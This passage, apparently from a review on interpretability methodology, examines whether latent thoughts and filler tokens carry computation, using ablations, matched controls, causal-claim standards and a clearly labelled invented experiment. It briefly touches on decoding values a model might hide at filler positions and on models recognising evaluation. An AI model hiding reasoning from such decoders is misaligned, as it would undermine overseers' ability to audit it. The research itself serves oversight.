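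The transplant result counts against the idea that the thoughts contain a detailed plan for solving the problem. Thoughts transplanted from another problem disturbed the model less than having no thoughts, which suggests that filling the positions matters more than what fills them. Chang and colleagues argue that the transplants do transfer a plan, because 48.3% moved the model towards the donor's answer, compared with 30.0% for written reasoning. But if any increase in the probability of the donor's answer counts as a move towards it, 48.3% is about what chance would produce.

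### Zeros, noise and removal

In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) tested six conditions on one chess model before and after reinforcement learning. The model, based on Qwen3-14B, first learned to explain its moves in writing. A Coconut curriculum then replaced the first two sections of each explanation with four thoughts. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded legal moves according to their quality. The table gives the share of the model's moves that were legal on 100 chess positions.

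| What the four thought positions contain | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| One average thought, the same for every board | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of normal length | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44% | 57% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

An average thought contains no information about the current board, but it worked as well as the real ones. The thoughts therefore have at most a generic effect on whether the move is legal. A repeat with 1,000 chess positions after reinforcement learning gave similar results. Removing the thoughts or replacing them with padding hurt performance slightly but statistically significantly, while Kshirsagar detected no harm from average or random vectors.

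Kshirsagar also concludes that reinforcement learning made the model more robust. With zeroing, the model kept 16% of its original share of legal moves after reinforcement learning, compared with 2% before. But zeroing reduced the number of positions in which the model made a legal move by about the same amount both times, 49 after reinforcement learning and 47 before. All the results come from a single training run. They also concern the legality of moves rather than their strength, since the model chose the chess engine's preferred move only 9–10% of the time at every stage.

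Kshirsagar compares these results with *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, which applied similar interventions to a Qwen3-8B model on maths problems. Zeroing a latent step reduced accuracy from 100% to 33.3%, skipping it lowered accuracy by 19.0 points, and replacing it with a random vector of the same length lowered accuracy by 9.5 points. The order of severity is the same as in chess, but *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* treats this order as evidence that the latent step does causal work.

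Only the random-vector result gives much reason to think that the content of the latent step matters in the maths model, and that result may be fragile. The test included only problems that the model had already solved using a latent step, so any change in the answers could only lower the score. The three drops are exact multiples of 1/21, which suggests a small sample. If there were 21 problems, the random vector changed the outcome of two.

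In their February 2026 study, Li and colleagues also mainly used zeros, but replaced only one of the six thoughts at a time. On GSM8K, this changed 10–20% of answers or more in several models, while on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. Coconut was generally more sensitive than CODI, and stronger base models were less sensitive. Li and colleagues also found that changing an early thought often affected the last ones directly, whereas in written reasoning most of the influence passed from one step to the next. They conclude that thoughts have a causal function but some steps matter much more than others.

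They also stopped the models early and asked for an answer after each thought. On CommonsenseQA, the models solved most of the questions they could solve within a few thoughts, while on GSM8K the total solved often kept rising up to the sixth. This measure favours later thoughts because it counts a problem as solved if the answer was right at *any* stop so far. The total can't fall, even if a later thought turns a right answer into a wrong one.

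Differences between tasks explain some of the disagreement among these studies. Li and colleagues and Aswal and colleagues both found that thoughts matter more for arithmetic than for their other tasks, but Zhang and colleagues ran their swaps on MMLU, which contains only a small share of maths. The size of the effect also depends on the intervention. Replacing the chess model's thoughts with zeros would make them look essential, even though they look replaceable when an average vector is used instead.

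### What a matched control adds

Removing thoughts from a trained model measures how much that model has come to depend on them. Training a control measures how well the same network can do if it learns without the mechanism. The two can give very different answers, as Aswal and colleagues' results show:

| Base model and task | Coconut | Coconut, thoughts removed | Pause control |
|---|---|---|---|
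| GPT-2, graph task | 98.0% | 97.8% | 95.4% |
| GPT-2, arithmetic | 35.7% | 7.7% | 26.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, graph task | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, arithmetic | 33.2% | 12.1% | 26.8% |

Removing the feedback from GPT-2's Coconut lowers its arithmetic accuracy by 28 points, but a model trained without feedback scores only 9 points below the intact Coconut. The 9-point gap is a better estimate of what the feedback adds, and no ablation of Coconut could have produced it. The estimate is still uncertain because Aswal and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling test questions, which doesn't account for how much accuracy would vary if they trained the same model again.

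This problem is smaller with filler tokens. DeepSeek V3 did not need special training to use the dots, so removing them leaves an ordinary prompt, whereas removing Coconut's thoughts leaves an unusual one.

The pause control keeps the extra positions, so comparing it with Coconut can't show what those positions add. That would require a third model, trained on the same problems without thought positions. Removing the pause control's thought positions after training is no substitute, because it ablates a model that was trained with them.

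The control must also have the same curriculum as the model it is compared with. On arithmetic problems with Llama, the mixed-stage control scored 18 points higher than Coconut, while Coconut scored only 6 points higher than the pause control. If two models differed in both curriculum and mechanism, the effect of the curriculum could easily outweigh that of the feedback.

*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* makes its models better matched by starting four training runs from the same checkpoint, the last one at which the model still writes out every step. The first run continues with the standard Coconut curriculum. The second also trains each latent thought to predict a word from the step it replaces, the third replays earlier training stages, and the fourth combines both changes. A pause control could start from the same checkpoint, ideally with several runs of each kind.

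Kshirsagar's main conclusion is that latent reasoning improved the chess model mostly by shaping its weights during training, so the thoughts no longer matter when the model plays. That conclusion needs a control like this. The nearest comparison is a model that reasons in words, which played legal moves 52% of the time after reinforcement learning, against 61% for the latent model in its main evaluation. But the two models began reinforcement learning from different checkpoints and used different learning rates, and the verbal model trained for 500 steps while the latent model trained for 150. A better test would train the chess model on the same curriculum with fixed pause vectors, then apply the same reinforcement learning.

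Even a perfectly matched control would not show how Coconut uses its thoughts, because the control may learn a different method. If a pause control were as accurate as Coconut, Coconut might still calculate every intermediate result in its thoughts. Finding out whether it does would require tracing or transplants.

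## Matching the claim to the evidence: a procedure and a worked report

Researchers can describe the same ablation result as "overwriting the dots lowered accuracy" or "the model computes the sum at the dots." The second description needs more evidence because it explains the result rather than just reporting it. Several papers from 2026 propose standards for matching such claims to the experiments behind them.

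### Association, intervention and counterfactual

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about a model's internals into three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their running example is refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request.

- *Association:* The activations in a layer predict whether the model will refuse. This permits the claim that refusal is readable from that layer, but not that the layer produces it.
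- *Intervention:* Overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses. This permits a claim about the tested prompts and replacement, but not that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism.
- *Counterfactual:* The model complied with one particular harmful request, but would have refused if its activations had differed in a certain way. This is a claim about a single run.

Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one. For example, reading 79 from a dot with the logit lens shows an association, while transplanting the dot is an intervention.

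Joshi and colleagues think patching experiments rarely justify counterfactual claims, because such claims require a model of what stays fixed when the activation changes. This is a serious obstacle in medicine, where a doctor can't both give and withhold a drug from the same patient on the same day. It seems smaller in a frozen language model, since the experimenter can rerun the same question and change only the activations at the dots. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes a network as a system in which the input and the intervention together determine the output. We can therefore test directly whether the model would still have answered 80 with the gold and silver activations at the dots. It is harder to say whether it would have answered 80 "without computing anything at the dots", because that depends on what replaces the computation and whether other positions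 are allowed to take over.

Joshi and colleagues also separate sufficiency from necessity. If overwriting the dots changes the answer, the intervention is sufficient to change it, but the model may not need the dots, because it might reach the right answer another way without them. Joshi and colleagues recommend both corrupting clean runs and restoring corrupted ones, but for filler, deleting the dots is just as important.

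Claude Opus 4.5 classified 186 claims from 50 papers, with some human checking, to measure how often wording goes beyond evidence. In about 53% of cases, the wording could imply a higher level than the method supports. Papers repeatedly called a component "necessary" after an ablation, for example. The percentage is rough, because seven language models that repeated the classification gave figures from 34% to 66%. The study's coding rules also treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but its checklist for authors treats it as an association. Authors can avoid the problem by naming the measurement, as in "a probe predicted the sum from the dots with 80% accuracy".

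The filler studies contain similar gaps between claim and evidence. Baherwani and colleagues list improved performance with filler as "indicating the presence of invisible reasoning". But filler could also improve performance through a generic effect, and elsewhere in the paper they decline to attribute the improvement to extra computation alone.

### Identification assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in a different paper also titled *Position*, ask authors to state their *identification assumptions*. These are the conditions that must hold for a measured effect to support a causal claim. For activation patching, they list three:

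- The chosen components include every pathway that matters.
- The patch doesn't switch on pathways that are normally inactive.
- The score reflects the behaviour in question.

A large patching effect doesn't test any of these. Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if so, what strategy supports it. The main text should number the assumptions, test each core assumption or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed.

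Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions and four discussed none. One person coded all ten papers, which Lin and Liu had chosen deliberately, so the audit can't show how common the problem is. In a larger audit, two people coded 30 papers, and Lin and Liu report that none had such a section either. But the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the venue, which can't show what sections the main text has, so the larger audit adds almost nothing on this point.

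The recommendation doesn't depend on the audit, because an ablation at the dots needs such assumptions whatever other papers do:

| Assumption | Test | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from another question do little harm by themselves | Use a same-content donor | The fall in accuracy exaggerates the role of the content |
| The mask removes only information about the question | Let the dots read an averaged question instead | The mask may have disrupted the model |
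| Tokens after the dots don't keep the original information | Recompute those tokens after the swap | The swap understates the role of the dots |
| The score measures problem-solving | Count how many answers have the required format | The uplift may come from the format |

Lin and Liu consider the objection that lists of assumptions could become a formality. They reply that reviewers should distinguish real tests from boilerplate.

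### Statistical guarantees

Asiaee asks researchers to define exactly what average an experiment estimates:

θ = E[Y(X, I)]

X is an input drawn from a stated set, I is an intervention drawn from another stated set, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. For resampling at the dots, X could be a system of equations, I could be a randomly chosen donor, and Y could be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

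The choice of interventions can greatly change the result. Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a compressed version of it, while swapping some internal values for those from another image. When each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed in 98% of tests. When the chance was 50%, they agreed in 56%, so neither figure alone measures how accurately the compressed version describes the original.

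Asiaee also covers experimenters who check their results as they go. With 1,000 independent runs fixed in advance, a standard bound gives a 95% interval of ±4.3 percentage points around the average. The 95% guarantee fails if the experimenter checks every hundred runs and stops when the result looks good. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals that stays valid however often the experimenter checks. The simplest version gives ±9.5 points after 1,000 runs, so being able to stop at any time more than doubles the width.

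A better method gives a narrower interval when the scores vary little. In one test, Asiaee restored 13 attention heads in GPT-2 to their normal activations and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name came back. The better method needed 102 runs to establish that the average recovery was at least 90%, while the simplest method needed 1,875.

Experimenters who test many components or kinds of filler can correct for false positives by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With seventeen kinds of filler and an overall rate of 5%, each test is allowed about 0.3%.

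These methods make an estimate reliable, but Asiaee says explicitly that they don't solve the identification problem. Even a very precise measurement of accuracy under a mask doesn't show whether the mask removed only information about the question.

### Whether useful control is enough

Some researchers think exact explanations matter less than these standards suggest. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the company's interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress with proxy tasks, which stand in for a real safety goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gives the example of Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being evaluated, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Steering changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations.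 Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a feature can be useful for control even when the explanation of its mechanism is wrong.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations under which the method would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. A probe may work well on the data used to develop it but fail on other data because it relied on something merely correlated with the target. Knowing what a probe relies on helps predict when it will fail.

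Brauer and colleagues built a decoder for filler tokens. It applies the logit lens to the filler, subtracts each token's average score across questions, and adds up the results across layers and positions. Another language model then guesses the hidden values from the 50 highest-scoring tokens without seeing the prompt. For sums of two atomic numbers in DeepSeek V3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had both numbers in its top two guesses in 82.3% of cases. This fell to 39.2% when the researchers replaced the true numbers in the list with random ones, so Sonnet wasn't relying only on other clues, such as the names of elements.

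An auditor could use this decoder without knowing whether the model computed the numbers at the dots or copied them there. But Brauer and colleagues tested it on tasks whose intermediate values are single numbers or names, and on models that had no incentive to hide them. To trust it on other tasks, the auditor would need to know more about what models do at filler positions.

How much explanation is needed therefore depends on the decision. Comparing a model's scores on the same questions with and without dots is enough to show whether the dots raise its score. A claim that the model reasons at the dots needs more evidence than that, whether or not the claim has a practical use.

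### An ordered procedure for token positions

Before running anything, the experimenter should specify the step of the task under study, such as computing cad = 79 in the earlier equations, and fix the questions, filler, donors, scoring rule and number of runs. The tests then build towards stronger claims:

1. **"These positions affect the output."** Run the same questions with and without filler, and again with the filler before the question. A reliable difference between the runs with and without filler permits this claim, even if the effect is generic.
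2. **"They carry question-specific content."** Overwrite the whole row of dots in every layer, since single dots may back each other up. Use one donor with the same values in different words and another with different values. The claim follows if accuracy falls much further with the different values.
3. **"Values are computed here."** Find the layer at which the value first becomes available at the question's own tokens. Let the dots read the question only in earlier layers, and check whether the value still appears at the dots. Then change it there and check that the answer changes accordingly.
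4. **"Computation here adds capability."** Block that computation and see whether the uplift disappears. The model should now fail questions that it reliably solves only with filler, while still solving most of those it can solve without filler.

If filler makes no difference in step 1, step 2 can still support the claim that the dots carry content, but not that they add capability.

### An invented report on 1,000 questions

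The following experiment is invented. A model answers 1,000 systems of equations under five conditions:

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No filler | 400 |
| Fifty dots after the question | 470 |
| Dots resampled from a question with different values | 260 |
| Dots resampled from a reworded question with the same values | 465 |
| Dots unable to read the question | 405 |

**400 and 470.** The paired results for the first two conditions are:

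| | Right with dots | Wrong with dots |
|---|---|---|
| Right without dots | 350 | 50 |
| Wrong without dots | 120 | 480 |

*McNemar's test* uses only the questions whose outcome changed. If the dots made no difference, each of these 170 questions would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. With b gains and c losses, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (120 − 50)² / (120 + 50) = 70² / 170 ≈ 28.8.

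Chance alone would produce a statistic above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and one as high as 28.8 less than once in ten million. The 95% interval for the uplift runs from about 4.5 to 9.5 percentage points. If the model had instead gained 270 questions and lost 200, the uplift would still be 7 points, but the statistic would be only 10.4. The test assumes the questions are independent, so it would exaggerate the evidence if many were near-copies.

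Brauer and colleagues used this test on the sums of two facts, where counting filler corrected 135 of DeepSeek V3's answers. Their p-value of about 0.0005 implies that the model also got roughly 80 to 85 questions wrong with the filler that it had answered correctly without it.

Chance almost certainly doesn't explain the invented result, so we can claim that the dots affect the output. The effect could still be generic, such as a change in the answer format.

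With activations from a reworded question, the model gets 465 answers right, only 5 fewer than without the replacement. With activations from a question with different values, it gets 260 right, which is 210 fewer. Using activations from another question therefore can't by itself explain most of the fall, and the dots must carry question-specific content that affects the answers. If the score with the reworded question had been 280, this claim would be much weaker, because almost any replacement would have caused a similar fall.

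The 210 lost answers don't measure how much the dots add, because at most 120 of them can be to questions that the model solves only with dots. The other 90 or more must be to questions that it also solves without dots. The model doesn't need the dots for those questions, but wrong activations at the dots are enough to make the answer wrong. Joshi and colleagues describe this difference between sufficiency and necessity.

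**405.** When the mask stops the dots from attending to the question, the model does about as well as it does without dots. It still has fifty extra tokens and the same answer format, so if the mask did no other damage, a generic effect is not the main source of the gain. The gain would then depend on information from the question reaching the dots.

The total alone can't show whether the mask did other damage. Here are two ways to get 405, depending on which questions the model still solves:

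| Questions the model originally solved | Number | Mask removes the gain | Mask does general harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With and without dots | 350 | 340 | 260 |
| Only with dots | 120 | 20 | 100 |
| Only without dots | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Neither way | 480 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **405** | **405** |

If the mask removes the gain, the model fails most of the questions it had solved only with dots. If the mask does general harm, the model still solves most of those questions but fails many that it could solve without dots, so the drop is weak evidence about where the gain came from. The experimenter should report this breakdown and run the mask with an averaged question.

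Some of the 120 gains are probably chance, so the experimenter should also repeat each question several times.

Even the more favourable breakdown is consistent with a small generic effect. Compared with the run without filler, the model gets 20 more questions right but 15 others wrong, a net gain of 5. The 95% interval for the net change runs from a loss of about 7 questions to a gain of about 17, so up to about a quarter of the original 70-question uplift could remain.

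None of the five figures shows where the model first computed the values. The model might compute cad = 79 at the dots, copy it there from the line that defines cad, or copy only the numbers in the question there, making them easier to read from the answer position. Resampling and masking could lower accuracy in all three cases. If copying alone produced the gain, the dots would add capability by improving access to the numbers, not by allowing extra arithmetic.

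An accurate abstract would say that fifty dots raised accuracy by 7 points on these equations, that the answers depended on question-specific content at the dots, and that most of the gain disappeared when a mask kept the dots from attending to the question. It would also say that the experiment didn't test where the model first computed the intermediate values or whether the mask did other damage.

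### Changing one number

Suppose the model solves 468 questions instead of 405 when the dots can't attend to the question, and everything else stays the same. Almost all of the uplift then remains, even though the dots contain no information about the problem. The model therefore can't be calculating 79 at the dots, or even holding a copy of it there.

The resampling results still show that the dots carry question-specific content when they can attend to the question, and that the answers depend on this content. But the model does as well without it, so the dots were only storing information or doing displaced computation, and the accuracy gain comes from a generic effect. The abstract could still report that the dots improve accuracy and that the model normally uses their content, but it could no longer suggest that the gain comes from computation about the question at the dots.
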